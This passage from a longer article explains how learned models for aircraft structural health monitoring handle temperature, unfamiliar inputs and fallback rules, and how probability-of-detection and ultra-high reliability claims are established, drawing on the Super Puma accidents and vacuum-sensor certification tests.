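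*Roadmap* (Laflamme, Blasch and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert views on AI in structural monitoring, names temperature and changing loads among the biggest difficulties. In one chapter, U.S. Air Force researchers expect models trained on simple shapes under controlled conditions to fail under unforeseen conditions. They recall that a first wave of interest in aircraft monitoring collapsed in the 1980s after extensive false calls and possible missed damage. More data only partly solves the problem. They describe an algorithm that measures fatigue cracks in bolt holes from eddy-current readings. Its developers used more than three million simulations and about 4,000 test samples, but it still did not handle outliers robustly.

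### Correcting for temperature

Engineers often correct for temperature by mounting a second grating beside the first, on a loose strip of the same aluminium. The strip carries no load, so the second grating's wavelength changes only with temperature, and they subtract that change from the main reading. If the strip is 1 °C warmer than the skin, the error is 0.04 nm, a third of the crack's effect. The temperature difference could easily exceed 1 °C on a wing that has just climbed from a hot runway into cold air.

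Engineers can also record the temperature, fit a curve to readings from the undamaged wing in varied weather, and then look for departures from the curve. If the readings used for the fit cover only 5 °C to 25 °C, the curve's value at −40 °C is a guess. If a crack starts while engineers are still collecting those readings, its effect is built into the curve as if it were normal.

For ultrasonic sensors, engineers can store healthy signals at many temperatures and subtract the closest match from the new one, or stretch a stored signal in time until it fits. The stretching has to be limited, because a flexible enough correction will also remove part of the change caused by a crack.

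### Why the stated uncertainty often fails

Some changes in conditions produce signals unlike any in the training data, and a good uncertainty estimate can widen in response. Others change the meaning of a signal that looks ordinary. For example, a grating reading that is 0.12 nm low is common in the training data, so a model with no temperature input cannot detect that a temperature change caused it. Every network in an ensemble can then give the same wrong answer.

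A flaw in the training data can have the same effect. In an example from outside aviation, Pyle (2023) at the University of Bristol trained 60 networks for pipeline inspection, described in *Application of machine learning to ultrasonic nondestructive evaluation*. The networks learned to measure cracks from simulated ultrasonic images and were then tested on images from laboratory experiments. The simulation assumed that the distance from the sensors to the crack was large compared with the crack's size, which was untrue for 5 mm cracks. All the networks underestimated the size of these cracks, which is the dangerous direction for an error. In the best version of the ensemble, the average uncertainty for these cracks was higher than the uncertainty for 92% of the other laboratory images, but it was still small compared with the actual error.

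A single network has another weakness, called feature collapse. The network compresses each signal into a shorter list of numbers, and a strange signal can end up with almost the same list as a familiar one, so the later layers cannot separate them. To counter this, each network in Pyle's best version has residual connections, which carry the input past some of the layers so that differences survive, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch those differences.

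Ensembles are useful for ranking predictions by likely error. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning in Ultrasonic Crack Characterization* (Pyle, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation between stated uncertainty and error of 0.95 for a plain ensemble and 0.98 for a modified ensemble, against 0.84 for Monte Carlo dropout. The uncertainty understated the error in the laboratory images, so engineers would need some real measurements to rescale it.

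Conformal prediction loses its coverage guarantee when new cases differ from those set aside for calibration. Suppose the intervals cover 96% of cracks on warm days and 36% on cold days, and 90% of the set-aside cases come from warm days. Overall coverage is then 90%, as intended. In a winter when half the readings are cold, it falls to 66%. Engineers can restore the 90% coverage by giving the cold set-aside cases more weight, but only if they have enough of them and the relationship between signal, temperature and crack size hasn't changed.

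### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A model may be more useful if it rejects inputs it cannot handle. Fakih, Wilcox and colleagues tried this at Bristol in *Self- and Domain-Awareness for Machine Learning in NDE and SHM*, using simulated ultrasonic signals from corroded metal. Their 12,415 cases varied in thickness and in the roughness of the corroded surface. They aimed to estimate thicknesses between 5 and 16 mm to within 0.15 mm.

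The researchers trained 250 networks for each of 16 designs. Errors fell as the designs became more complex, then turned erratic, and the researchers chose the best design before that point. They needed at least 14 networks to meet the accuracy target, well above the usual five, and results improved little beyond 50 to 100.

The networks' predictions differed from each other much more on test cases far enough outside the training range of thickness and roughness. The resulting rule accepts an input only if the standard deviation of the predictions is below 0.1 mm.

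Fakih and colleagues set that cut-off by eye, from a plot that included the unfamiliar cases. They acknowledge that a designer would normally train on all the available data and would have no unfamiliar cases left to choose the cut-off with. The simulations also varied only the corrosion. A loose sensor or a repair might not make the networks disagree.

Pyle's tests included kinds of defect missing from the training data, such as drilled holes and cracks buried inside the metal. With the modified ensemble, an uncertainty cut-off that flagged 10% of the ordinary laboratory cracks would flag 60% of these unfamiliar defects and miss the rest. The hole with the lowest uncertainty was small and near the back wall, and its image looked the most like a surface crack. A cut-off set using only simulated images worked well for the modified ensemble, but with the plain ensemble it would have rejected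 almost every laboratory image.

Conformal methods can limit the number of false flags. Engineers calculate a novelty score for 999 inputs from ordinary conditions and flag a new input only if its score ranks among the ten highest of the resulting 1,000. If conditions have not changed, this flags 1% of inputs. The method does not limit the share of unfamiliar inputs that go unflagged.

Choosing the cut-off is a decision about costs. Najera-Flores, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Reasoner Based on Bayes Risk for Damage Detection in Structural Systems*, choose it by minimising the expected cost, or Bayes risk. Apart from a charge for waiting, the quantity is

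risk = P [D c₁ + (1 − D) c₂] + (1 − P) F c₃

where P is the chance of damage beforehand, D the chance that the detector finds it and F the chance of a false call. The costs are c₁ for damage found in time, c₂ for missed damage and c₃ for a false call.

For the wing hole, take €30,000 for opening the wing and repairing a crack, €500,000 for the expected loss from a missed crack and €5,000 for opening a sound wing. Two settings of one detector then compare as follows:

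| Chance that the hole is cracked | Finds 80% of cracks, 1% false calls | Finds 95% of cracks, 10% false calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | €174 | €553 |
| 1 in 20 | €6,248 | €3,150 |

When cracks are rare, the more sensitive setting mostly opens sound wings. When they are common, it is worth the extra false calls.

Najera-Flores and colleagues tested their method on a simulated rod, modeled as a chain of masses, springs and dampers with damage in one short section. They trained a network on the healthy rod. The network's last layer is a Gaussian process, so the variance of its predictions grows when the motion is unfamiliar. The detector compares the spread of that variance over recent readings with its spread for the healthy rod. As in the table, the acceptable rate of false calls rose with the chance of damage and the cost of missing it.

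Longer recordings made damage easier to detect, but they also delayed the decision, which the method counts as a cost. When the chance of damage was 10% and a miss cost only twice as much as a detection, the lowest-cost detector used the shortest recording. A miss in the wing example costs about 17 times as much as a detection, so the shortest recording would probably not be the best choice there. The method also treats any departure from the healthy signal as damage. The simulation included measurement noise but not cold days or loose sensors, either of which could raise the variance on an aircraft as much as a crack does.

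### Adapting to other structures

Engineers can also adapt the model to unfamiliar data instead of rejecting it. Pyle found that adversarial training made the best use of a few laboratory images. In this method, a second network learns to distinguish simulated images from real ones, while the main network learns to measure cracks from features that don't help the second network do so. Rezazadeh's thesis on damage detection handles mild shifts by giving less weight to training examples that would mislead the model in the new setting. *Uncertainty-quantified unsupervised transfer learning for ultrasonic-based corrosion detection in underwater steel pipes* (Lu, Haris and colleagues, 2025) combines adaptation with an ensemble so that the adapted model still gives an uncertainty estimate.

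Retraining a model on new readings can hide damage. Najera-Flores and colleagues retrained their network on readings from the damaged rod, which took 15 minutes, and the network's variance fell by several orders of magnitude. They did this deliberately, after detecting the damage, to update the model. A system that retrained automatically after every flag would treat a crack as normal.

Hughes and colleagues propose pooling data across a population of structures, which depends on how alike the structures are. An Airbus A380 fleet is a homogeneous population because the aircraft are nominally identical, though each varies around a typical form. For populations of mixed designs, they suggest describing each structure as a graph of its elements and joints, then comparing the graphs to find parts similar enough to share data. One measure divides the number of elements two structures share by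 the number of distinct elements across both. Two wings with 40 elements each, 30 of them in common, would score 30/50, or 0.6. The paper sets out a framework, using wind farms as its running example, and does not test it on aircraft.

The benefit is easiest to see for a new aircraft with few readings. Suppose the normal wavelength at the hole varies between aircraft with a standard deviation of 0.1 nm, and single readings on one aircraft scatter by the same amount. If four readings average 0.12 nm below the fleet's value, the combined estimate of this aircraft's normal reading is 0.096 nm below the fleet's value, with a standard deviation of 0.045 nm. That is far better than assuming the aircraft matches the fleet exactly. But if the wing already had a crack when the airline fitted the sensor, the estimate of the normal reading now includes 80% of the crack's effect. Comparing aircraft also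 does little to reveal ageing glue if it ages at the same rate on all of them.

### The Super Puma accidents

Two Super Puma helicopter accidents show how monitoring can fail when damage takes an unexpected form. In both, a fatigue crack broke a planet gear in the main rotor gearbox, and the rotor came off. All 16 people on board died off Scotland in April 2009, and all 13 died near Turøy, Norway, in April 2016. Neither accident involved learned models. The monitoring on the 2009 helicopter compared vibration measurements with set thresholds, and magnetic detectors caught metal particles from the gearbox oil.

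In *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, the British accident investigators Jarvis and Sleight (2011) found no vibration measurement above its threshold on the day of the accident. Two indicators had been rising since October 2008, when mechanics replaced a neighbouring gearbox, but the investigators traced the rise to a problem with a sensor's location. The manufacturer later calculated extra indicators and found two that rose in the final weeks, but its experts said they would not have recommended maintenance on that basis. The bearings inside planet gears move around as the gears turn and give off faint, high-frequency vibrations. A review of every known case of flaking on these gears' bearing surfaces in this helicopter type found no change in vibration in any of them.

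The system logged 667 warnings from the particle detector on 24 March, eight days before the accident, but the ground station raised no alert because the data card had not closed down correctly. It logged another 170 the next day. Mechanics found nothing on the detector after that day's last flight, but later the same day they found a single particle. It had come from the gear that later failed, but the maintenance staff did not recognise it as a sign of damage. Extra checks over the next 31 flying hours found nothing more, and the next warnings came in the last minutes of the fatal flight. The investigators could not explain the hundreds of earlier warnings and thought a recording fault was possible.

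The detector's designers had assumed that a failing planet gear would flake and shed many particles. Debris had appeared for weeks before a similar accident to an older Puma in Brunei in 1980, but the gear that failed in 2009 left only one particle. A ring of magnets meant to keep debris out of the lower part of the gearbox also made detection less likely, and within weeks of the 2009 accident the European regulator ordered operators to remove it.

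Jarvis and Sleight then had GE Aviation analyse the vibration data with a method closer to machine learning, which models normal vibration from a fleet of healthy gearboxes and flags departures. In trials on other helicopters, it had found problems that the thresholds missed. On the accident helicopter it found nothing related to the broken gear, whose data fitted well within the fleet's normal range. A better uncertainty estimate would not have helped, because the crack had left no recognisable trace in the measurements. GE also could not obtain reports on the condition of gearboxes that operators had removed during its trials, so nobody could learn what the unusual readings had meant.

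According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland county, Norway* (2018), the 2016 crack started at a tiny pit and grew beneath the surface, and the rotor detached without warning. The board had already judged in its preliminary report, *The Helicopter Accident at Turøy* (2016), that existing warning systems were unlikely to detect a crack that grew this way. The European certification rules for large helicopters had no performance requirements for particle detectors, and the board recommended introducing them. It added that a sufficiently effective warning system might not be possible for such parts.

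### Fallback rules

When an input is unfamiliar, the airline needs a rule that does not depend on the model. Pyle suggests sending flagged cases to a human inspector, taking more measurements or using a conventional method. For the wing hole, where monitoring has allowed the airline to postpone inspections, the rules could be:

1. Before the system enters service, engineers list the temperatures, loads, sensor types and repairs it covers, and set a cut-off for novelty. Any reading outside these limits counts as unfamiliar.
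2. A missing or corrupted reading counts as unfamiliar too. On the 2009 helicopter, the data-card fault looked the same as a day without warnings.
3. After an unfamiliar reading, mechanics take another one within a set number of flights, under known conditions such as a hangar at 15 °C.
4. If that reading is also unfamiliar, the hole returns to the fixed inspection schedule, counted from the last time inspectors opened the wing.
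5. Monitoring can replace inspections again only after mechanics have found the cause and inspectors have checked the hole. Until then, engineers do not retrain the model on the flagged readings.

The fourth rule is expensive. Suppose monitoring has allowed the airline to extend the interval from 6,000 to 12,000 flights, and the flag appears at flight 9,000. Under the old schedule the inspection is already 3,000 flights late, so the airline has to do it almost at once. Restarting the 6,000-flight count from the last familiar reading would allow up to 6,000 more flights, but it assumes that the model was right until the flag appeared. If the glue has been failing slowly, the readings may have been wrong for months. A short grace period, so that the inspection can wait for a planned hangar visit, is easier to defend.

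Monitoring isn't worth its cost if too many holes return to the old inspection schedule. The longer interval saves the airline one €5,000 inspection per hole every 12,000 flights. If monitoring costs €3,000 per hole over that time, it saves money only if fewer than 40% of the holes return to the old schedule. Fifty independent readings per hole, each with a 1% chance of being falsely flagged as unfamiliar, would send back 39%. Requiring a second unfamiliar reading to confirm the first cuts this to about 0.5%.

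In practice the flags are not independent, since a cold spell outside the training range could flag all 200 wings in a fleet at once. If the repeat readings are also unfamiliar and half the wings are past 6,000 flights, the airline has to open those 100, at a cost of €500,000. A hangar that can take five a week would need 20 weeks. Managers may then be tempted to raise the cut-off until the flags stop.

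Raising the cut-off makes sense only with evidence that the extra readings are harmless, and fallback inspections can provide some of it. Each inspection shows the condition of a hole that gave an unfamiliar reading, so inspections over a cold winter could teach the model what uncracked wings look like in the cold. They would teach it little about cracked wings in the cold unless inspectors found some. The airline still needs some inspections that do not depend on the model, because the model would never flag a crack like the one in the 2009 gear.

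## How is the detection of damage proved reliable?

Unlike the crack in the 2009 gear, most cracks leave a recognisable trace once they are long enough, and engineers need to know how long that is. They plot the probability of detection against crack length. To draw this curve, they test the detection method on specimens with real cracks and measure the cracks by some other means.

### Fitting the curve

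The simplest record of such a test is a list of crack lengths with a hit or a miss beside each. Engineers commonly fit this curve to it:

ln [POD(a) / (1 − POD(a))] = α + β ln a

POD(a) is the probability of detecting a crack of length a. Software chooses α and β to make the observed hits and misses as likely as possible. A larger β makes the POD curve steeper. If the fit for the wing hole gave α = 0 and β = 6, with lengths in millimetres, the probability of detection would be 50% at 1 mm, 90% at 1.44 mm and 98.5% at 2 mm.

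The usual guide for these tests is a US military handbook, MIL-HDBK-1823A. It suggests 60 to 100 specimens and assumes that the measurements are independent of each other (Kessler and Schubert Kabban, 2023, *Covariance of Limit Defining Pairs (CLDP)*).

A hit-or-miss record discards information, since a faint signal and a strong one both count as hits. If the instrument gives a number, â, engineers can use its size instead. They plot it against crack length on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and measure the scatter around it:

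ln â = b₀ + b₁ ln a + scatter

POD(a) = Φ[(b₀ + b₁ ln a − ln t) / s]

Here t is the alarm threshold, s is the standard deviation of the scatter, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a 1 mm crack typically gives a signal of 10 units, the signal grows in proportion to the length, and s is 0.25. With the threshold at 10 units, the probability of detection is 50% at 1 mm and 90% at 1.38 mm. Roach and Rice (2017) point out in *Convergence of Multiple Statistical Methods for Calculating the Probability of Detection* that this method can give narrower confidence bounds than one based on hits and misses. The method works only if the points follow a straight line with even scatter.

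### Ninety per cent detection with 95% confidence

A fitted probability-of-detection curve is an estimate from a limited number of cracks. Engineers therefore usually quote a90/95, the crack length at which they have 95% confidence that the probability of detection is at least 90%. This is longer than the length at which the fitted curve reaches 90%.

For a single crack length, engineers can run a test that needs no curve. Inspectors examine 29 separate cracks of that length and must find all of them. If the true probability of detection were only 90%, the chance of 29 finds in a row would be

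0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

and a worse method would have an even smaller chance. A method that falls short of 90% therefore passes less than 5% of the time. With 28 cracks the chance would be 5.2%, just above the limit. Engineers who want to allow one miss need 46 cracks.

Good methods often fail the test. A method that finds 95% of such cracks has only a 23% chance of passing, and one that finds 99% still fails a quarter of the time. The test also doesn't measure detection at other crack lengths, and 90% is a modest standard for a detector that might replace an inspection. To show 99% detection with the same confidence, inspectors would have to find 299 cracks out of 299, and to show 99.9% they would have to find 2,995 out of 2,995.

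The calculation multiplies 29 probabilities together, which is valid only if the 29 results are independent, so 29 readings of one crack do not count as 29 trials.

### Cracks that grow under a fixed sensor

An inspector can use one probe on many specimens, but a glued sensor covers one place and cannot be moved, so every crack in the test needs its own specimen and sensor. Testing 60 specimens is therefore expensive, while taking extra readings costs almost nothing.

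Kessler and Schubert Kabban, funded by the U.S. Air Force, glued a thin gauge containing carbon nanotubes to each of 60 notched aluminium bars and bent the bars repeatedly until the cracks were about 2 mm long. The gauge's electrical resistance rises as a crack runs beneath it. They took about 100 readings from each bar, or 6,000 in all, but the errors in readings of the same growing crack are correlated, so the test contained only 60 independent cases.

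To keep the readings independent, they drew one at random from each bar, fitted the hit-or-miss curve, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% length varied by about 20% depending on which readings were drawn. With fewer than 40 bars, the 95% bound grew rapidly, and some fits gave no usable answer.

Their alternative uses two readings just before each gauge's alarm and two just after it, with a correction for the fact that all four come from one bar. The results stayed stable with fewer than 20 bars. A small sample can by chance give a 90% length that is too short, so they add a penalty calculated from the full set of 60 bars. A new type of sensor would therefore need one large test before the smaller ones could begin. The small samples also came from the same 60 bars, so the results cannot show whether bars from another laboratory would behave the same way.

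*Statistical Methods for Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (Meeker, Roach and Kessler, 2019) compares two other approaches. One, a random-effects model, uses all the readings but gives each combination of crack and sensor its own signal curve and estimates how much those curves differ. The other records only the length of each crack when the sensor first gives a lasting alarm. The probability of detection at length a is then the share of cracks that sensors detect before they reach a.

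With one length per crack, the results are independent again. If the logarithms of the lengths follow a normal distribution, engineers can calculate a90/95 with a one-sided tolerance bound:

log a90/95 = x̄ + K s

Here x̄ is the average of the logarithms and s their standard deviation. K allows for the uncertainty in both, and depends on the number of cracks n:

K = t′ / √n

where t′ is the 95th percentile of a non-central t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and non-centrality 1.282√n. In practice engineers look K up in a table. It is 2.355 for 10 cracks, 2.210 for 12 and 1.926 for 20, and approaches 1.282 for very large samples.

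Suppose engineers grow ten cracks at copies of the wing hole, and the sensors detect them at these lengths, in millimetres:

0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6

The base-10 logarithms have an average of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.095, so

log a90/95 = 0.055 + 2.355 × 0.095 ≈ 0.279

which gives 1.9 mm. The sensors found every crack by 1.6 mm, and the best estimate of the 90% length is only 1.5 mm. The rest is a penalty for having just ten cracks. Twenty cracks with the same average and spread would give 1.7 mm.

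If these lengths count only the part of the crack beneath the sensor, engineers must add the distance from the hole to the sensor's edge. If the sensor sits 1 mm from the hole, the 90% length rises from 1.9 mm to 2.9 mm. In the wing example, a crack takes about 9,600 flights to grow from 1.9 mm to the critical 5 mm, but only about 5,400 from 2.9 mm.

The formula assumes that the logarithms of the crack lengths follow a bell curve. Engineers can test this assumption, but with ten cracks they would detect only a gross departure from it. The assumption has little effect on the bound for 90% detection but a large effect at higher detection rates. The same ten lengths give a bound of 3.5 mm for 99.9% detection, and the sensor found every crack in the test well before it reached that length.

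### The vacuum-sensor tests

The most extensive evidence from aircraft is for comparative vacuum monitoring, which uses no learned model. Its sensor is a stick-on plastic patch in which vacuum galleries alternate with channels at atmospheric pressure. The galleries leak when a crack opens beneath them. Mechanics connect an instrument to the patch and get an alarm if the reading exceeds a fixed threshold.

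Sandia National Laboratories tested the sensors for the FAA. Roach and Rice (2020), in *Application and Certification of Comparative Vacuum Monitoring Sensors for Structural Health Monitoring*, describe how engineers grew fatigue cracks in riveted aluminium panels until the sensors gave an alarm. A crack counted as detected only if the alarm persisted with the load removed, since a crack may close when nothing pulls on it. The tolerance formula gave these lengths for 90% detection with 95% confidence, in millimetres:

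| Sheet thickness | Alloy 2024-T3, bare | Alloy 2024-T3, primed | Alloy 7075-T6, primed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 mm | 1.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 1.80 mm | not tested | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| 2.54 mm | 6.91 | 2.29 | 0.58 |

The longest detectable crack length is 13 times the shortest, even though the tests used the same kind of sensor on two common aircraft alloys. Roach and Rice think primer helps because it is brittle and splits along with the metal beneath it. A result for one combination of alloy, thickness and coating therefore cannot be applied to another. The lengths also exclude the gap between the hole and the sensor's first channel, which adds about 0.6 mm and more than doubles the shortest length.

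Cracks may have to be much longer to be detected with a probability well above 90%. In a worked calculation from 12 cracks in bare 1.02 mm sheet, the length detected with 90% probability was 1.4 mm, but the 99.9% length was 18 mm. With primer and ten cracks, the corresponding lengths were 0.6 and 2.6 mm.

Conditions on the aircraft can also change the result. In early tests on fittings from the centre wing box of the Boeing 737, the sensor detected cracks after they had run an average of 2.4 mm under it. On an aircraft, a sealant that keeps fuel vapour out covers the fittings and stops outside air from reaching the crack, so the alarm sounds only once the crack connects two sensor channels. With sealant on all 20 test fittings, the average rose to 5.3 mm.

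The tolerance formula gave 6.6 mm for the sealed fittings. Roach and Rice added the average distance from the centre of the hole to the sensor, 14.0 mm, to get 20.6 mm, well below the 33 mm that the existing visual inspection required. But adding an average ignores differences in sensor placement. Applying the formula to the 20 total crack lengths instead gives about 22 mm, which is still well below 33 mm.

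They also tried a hit-or-miss fit on the fittings, which gave 6.3 mm instead of 6.6 mm. To get enough data, they expanded the 20 results into 65 hits and misses by assuming what the sensors would have shown at other lengths. They state that this is statistically invalid and useful only for comparison. In their 2017 tests on a helicopter frame part, the tolerance, hit-or-miss and signal-size methods also agreed closely. Since all three methods used the same cracks and some interpolated readings, their agreement is weak evidence that new cracks would give the same answer.

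The sensors gave no false calls in more than 200 fatigue tests. If each test counts as one trial, the false-call rate is below about 1.5% per test, with 95% confidence. The rate could be far lower, but 200 tests are too few to show that.

### Vacuum sensors on airliners

Northwest and Delta fitted 26 of the sensors to four airliners from 2004, and 22 remained in use. Monitoring lasted more than seven years. The airlines had put the sensors where they expected no cracks, so the flights tested durability rather than detection.

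Delta then fitted 68 sensors to the wing boxes of seven 737s and read them every 90 days. Three of the 68 (4.4%) failed, although the Sandia report gives the failure rate as 2.9%. Roach and Rice blame poor surface preparation under time pressure. The danger is limited because a sensor that comes loose leaks and raises an alarm, and the instrument checks that air can flow through the channels before it looks for a crack. Mechanics then have to inspect the place with another method.

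Approvals for airline use came one location at a time. Boeing added the sensors to its manual of standard test methods in 2005 or 2006, and in 2016 it accepted them as an alternative way of inspecting the wing-box fittings. The FAA gave its first certificate for the technology in March 2022, according to AviationPros' *SMS Completes Installation of CVM Sensor Kits on Delta Aircraft*. The certificate covers the structure around a Wi-Fi antenna on the 737-800, where the sensors are an alternative to certain required inspections, according to Aviation Week's *Structural Health Sensors Come Of Age*.

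The next location, the aft pressure bulkhead, is more critical. It closes off the rear of the pressurised cabin, and airlines have found cracks there on older 737s. Inspectors can check it from behind every 1,200 flights or from the front every 3,800, but the front inspection means removing the rear galley. In *Testing for Certification of CVM Sensors on the 737NG Aft Pressure Bulkhead*, Tidwell, Jarecki and colleagues write that sensors should cut an inspection from 24 hours to 15 minutes. Boeing had to add tests for this location. In one, engineers squeezed cracked specimens in a fixture to see whether compression would close the leak. In another, they checked whether primer and anti-corrosion compounds would still split over a crack at very low stress. The sensors passed both.

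By March 2025 Delta had installed the system on 62 aircraft to collect data, and Boeing expected to issue a bulletin that December allowing its use. The sensors would keep the 1,200-flight interval of the rear inspection, so they would make access quicker but would not reduce the number of checks. Even after all the tests, Boeing and the FAA were considering keeping the traditional inspection as well until the sensors had proved reliable in service. Tidwell and colleagues warn that the savings will stall unless engineers find statistical methods that allow monitoring to be the only inspection.

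That is a cautious approach to a device that works on a simple physical principle and gave no false calls in testing, and a learned model can fail in more ways.

### What changes with a learned model

With a learned model, the airline decides what score or probability triggers an alarm, and each choice produces a different detection curve. Take the earlier signal-size example, and suppose that sound holes typically score 4 units, with a standard deviation of 0.35 on the natural-logarithm scale. An airline with 200 wings gets one reading per wing on each of five flights a day, or 1,000 readings a day:

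| Alarm threshold | Length at 90% detection | False calls per reading | False calls per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.10 mm | 2.4% | about 8,700 |
| 10 | 1.38 mm | 0.44% | about 1,600 |
| 15 | 2.07 mm | 0.008% | about 29 |
| 20 | 2.76 mm | 0.0002% | about 1 |

A false-call rate of 0.44% would be excellent for an inspector who visits each wing every few years, but in a system that takes 365,000 readings a year it means more than four false alarms a day. The airline would have to raise the threshold to 15 or 20, which would make the 90% length 50% to 100% longer than at 10. A detection curve measured with the threshold at 10 would no longer describe the system in use.

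Jarmer and Kessler (2015) studied the trade-off between finding flaws and raising false alarms in a system that sends ultrasonic waves through a structure. They produced detection curves, as well as curves that plot the chance of finding a flaw of a given size against the chance of a false alarm. An airline needs to know both chances at the threshold it will use.

The last rows of the table depend on the extreme tail of the noise, which a short test cannot measure. To show with 95% confidence that the false-call rate is below 0.008% per reading, engineers would need about 37,000 independent readings from undamaged holes with no false calls. Flights could supply that many readings in weeks, but they would not be independent, since a cold spell can affect the whole fleet at once.

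If the alarm depends on the probability the model gives, even correcting the model's calibration moves the curve. In the earlier example, temperature scaling raised the average probability for the lowest group of holes from 3% to 6%. With an alarm at 5%, many holes would start to trigger it although nobody had retrained the network.

Retraining changes the curve less predictably. A new version can be more accurate on average and still miss cracks that the old one found. The old version's test results then no longer apply, so engineers have to repeat the detection test. If they kept the raw signals from the first test, they can run those through the new model instead of growing new cracks.

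Testing several versions on the same cracks, however, raises the chance that one of them finds every crack by luck. Suppose engineers try ten versions, each with a true detection probability of 90%, on the same 29 cracks. If the versions' results were independent, there would be a 38% chance that at least one version found all 29, compared with 4.7% for a single version. The versions would probably make similar mistakes, which would lower the chance, but it would still be above 4.7%. Once engineers have used a set of cracks to choose a version, they need different cracks to prove that it works.

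The test specimens must also be different parts from the ones in the training data. Consecutive readings from each of the 60 aluminium bars came from cracks that differed by about 0.02 mm. If engineers shuffled all 6,000 readings and set aside a fifth for testing, almost every bar would appear in both the training and test data. A network could then learn to recognise a bar by the quirks of its gauge and glue, and give roughly the crack length it had seen in that bar's other readings. It would do very well on the test but might fail on the first new bar.

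All the readings from one specimen therefore have to go to either training or testing. Specimens that share a metal sheet, a batch of sensors or a technician should also stay together if the aircraft will have different ones. This uses up specimens quickly. Splitting the 60 bars in half would leave 30 for the test, one more than the 29-trial rule requires.

If a model can reject unfamiliar signals, a test of its reliability must also settle how to count the rejections. If every rejection sends an inspector to the part, a rejected signal from a cracked hole can count as a detection, provided the inspector would find the crack. Rejections from sound holes then have to count as false calls. Leaving rejected signals out of both totals would make the model look better than it performs in airline use.

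### Simulated cracks

Because specimens are expensive, engineers also estimate detection curves by simulation. They model the physics of the sensor and the part, draw random values for whatever varies in service, such as the crack's angle, the sensor's position and the temperature, and calculate the signal for each simulated crack. They then fit the curve as if the signals were real. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection for Structural Health Monitoring of Flat Plates*, by Du, Yan and colleagues, proposes such a framework for sensors on flat plates.

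Simulation can cover combinations that would be too expensive to test in a laboratory, but it makes the result look more certain than it is. The penalty in the tolerance formula shrinks as the number of cracks grows. With 10,000 simulated cracks of the same average and spread as the ten above, a90/95 would fall from 1.9 mm to about 1.5 mm. The formula allows only for the limited number of cracks, not for errors in the simulated physics. If the simulation left out the variation in glue thickness, the spread would be too small, and running more simulations would not correct it. Pyle's simulated ultrasonic images contained an error of this kind.

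Engineers therefore have to check the simulation against real cracks, ideally by recording its predictions before they run the tests. A few tests can reveal a large error in the simulation but not a moderate one. Suppose the simulation predicts that the sensor at the wing hole finds 90% of cracks by the time they are 1.0 mm long. In the ten invented tests, six cracks were longer than that when the sensor detected them. If the prediction were right, at least six would be that long in only about one in 7,000 sets of ten tests. If the simulation predicts 1.3 mm instead, only two of the ten cracks were longer than predicted, and at least two would be in about a quarter of such sets by chance. The engineers could not reject that prediction, although their best estimate from the tests was 1.5 mm.

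Comparing only the average detection length would be an even weaker check, because the 90% length also depends on the spread. The real cracks should also cover the conditions that are hardest to simulate. For the wing-box sensors, the hardest condition was the sealant, which more than doubled the average detection length. A simulation of bare fittings could have matched the early tests perfectly and still given the wrong detection lengths for the aircraft.

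## What can be claimed when failures are too rare to test?

Finding 29 cracks out of 29 supports a claim of 90% detection. The limits on structural failure are closer to 1 in 10 million per flight, and no detection test comes near that. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

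(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, engineers can therefore claim a failure rate below 1%. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10 million takes 30 million trials without a failure. An airline that collects 1,000 readings a day from 200 wings would need 82 years to reach that number, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million. Readings from the same wing are also not independent, and nearly all of them would come from uncracked holes, which don't test whether the model finds cracks.

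### Why longer testing does not help

Engineers ran into this limit with flight-control software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) considers a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing errors found during testing hardly helps, because the common errors show up early and the rare ones remain. For one program, a fitted trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 errors to reach this reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

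Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the testing time falls to about 16 months. A crack model that gets one reading per flight looks like such a system. At a tenth of a second each, it could process 30 million stored signals in 35 days. But nobody has 30 million signals from cracked holes, and if engineers simulate them, the value of the test depends on how accurate the simulation is. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make much the same point about software in general. Cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so the doubt is now whether the test inputs and the judgement of each output are right.

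They had set out their original argument in 1993. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, they considered an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. For such an observer, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 without one, and a 99% chance of getting through about the next ten. The developers' past success adds only limited confidence. If their last eight products all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that the ninth does is (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%.

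The requirements are extreme because even very low failure rates add up across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a system averaging one catastrophic failure per billion hours still has about a 10% chance of causing one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. In 2011 they also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can claim. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

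### Starting from a cautious belief

Bayesian methods let engineers combine test results with what they already believe, which is useful only if the belief is justified. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, ask very little of the expert. The expert gives one limit, y, and the probability x that the true failure probability is above it. The calculation then assumes the worst distribution that fits. All the probability below the limit sits exactly at y, and the rest sits at certain failure, so the chance of failure on the next use is

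x + y − xy

An expert who is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses must allow for a failure probability of about 1 in 95, nearly all of which comes from the 1% of doubt.
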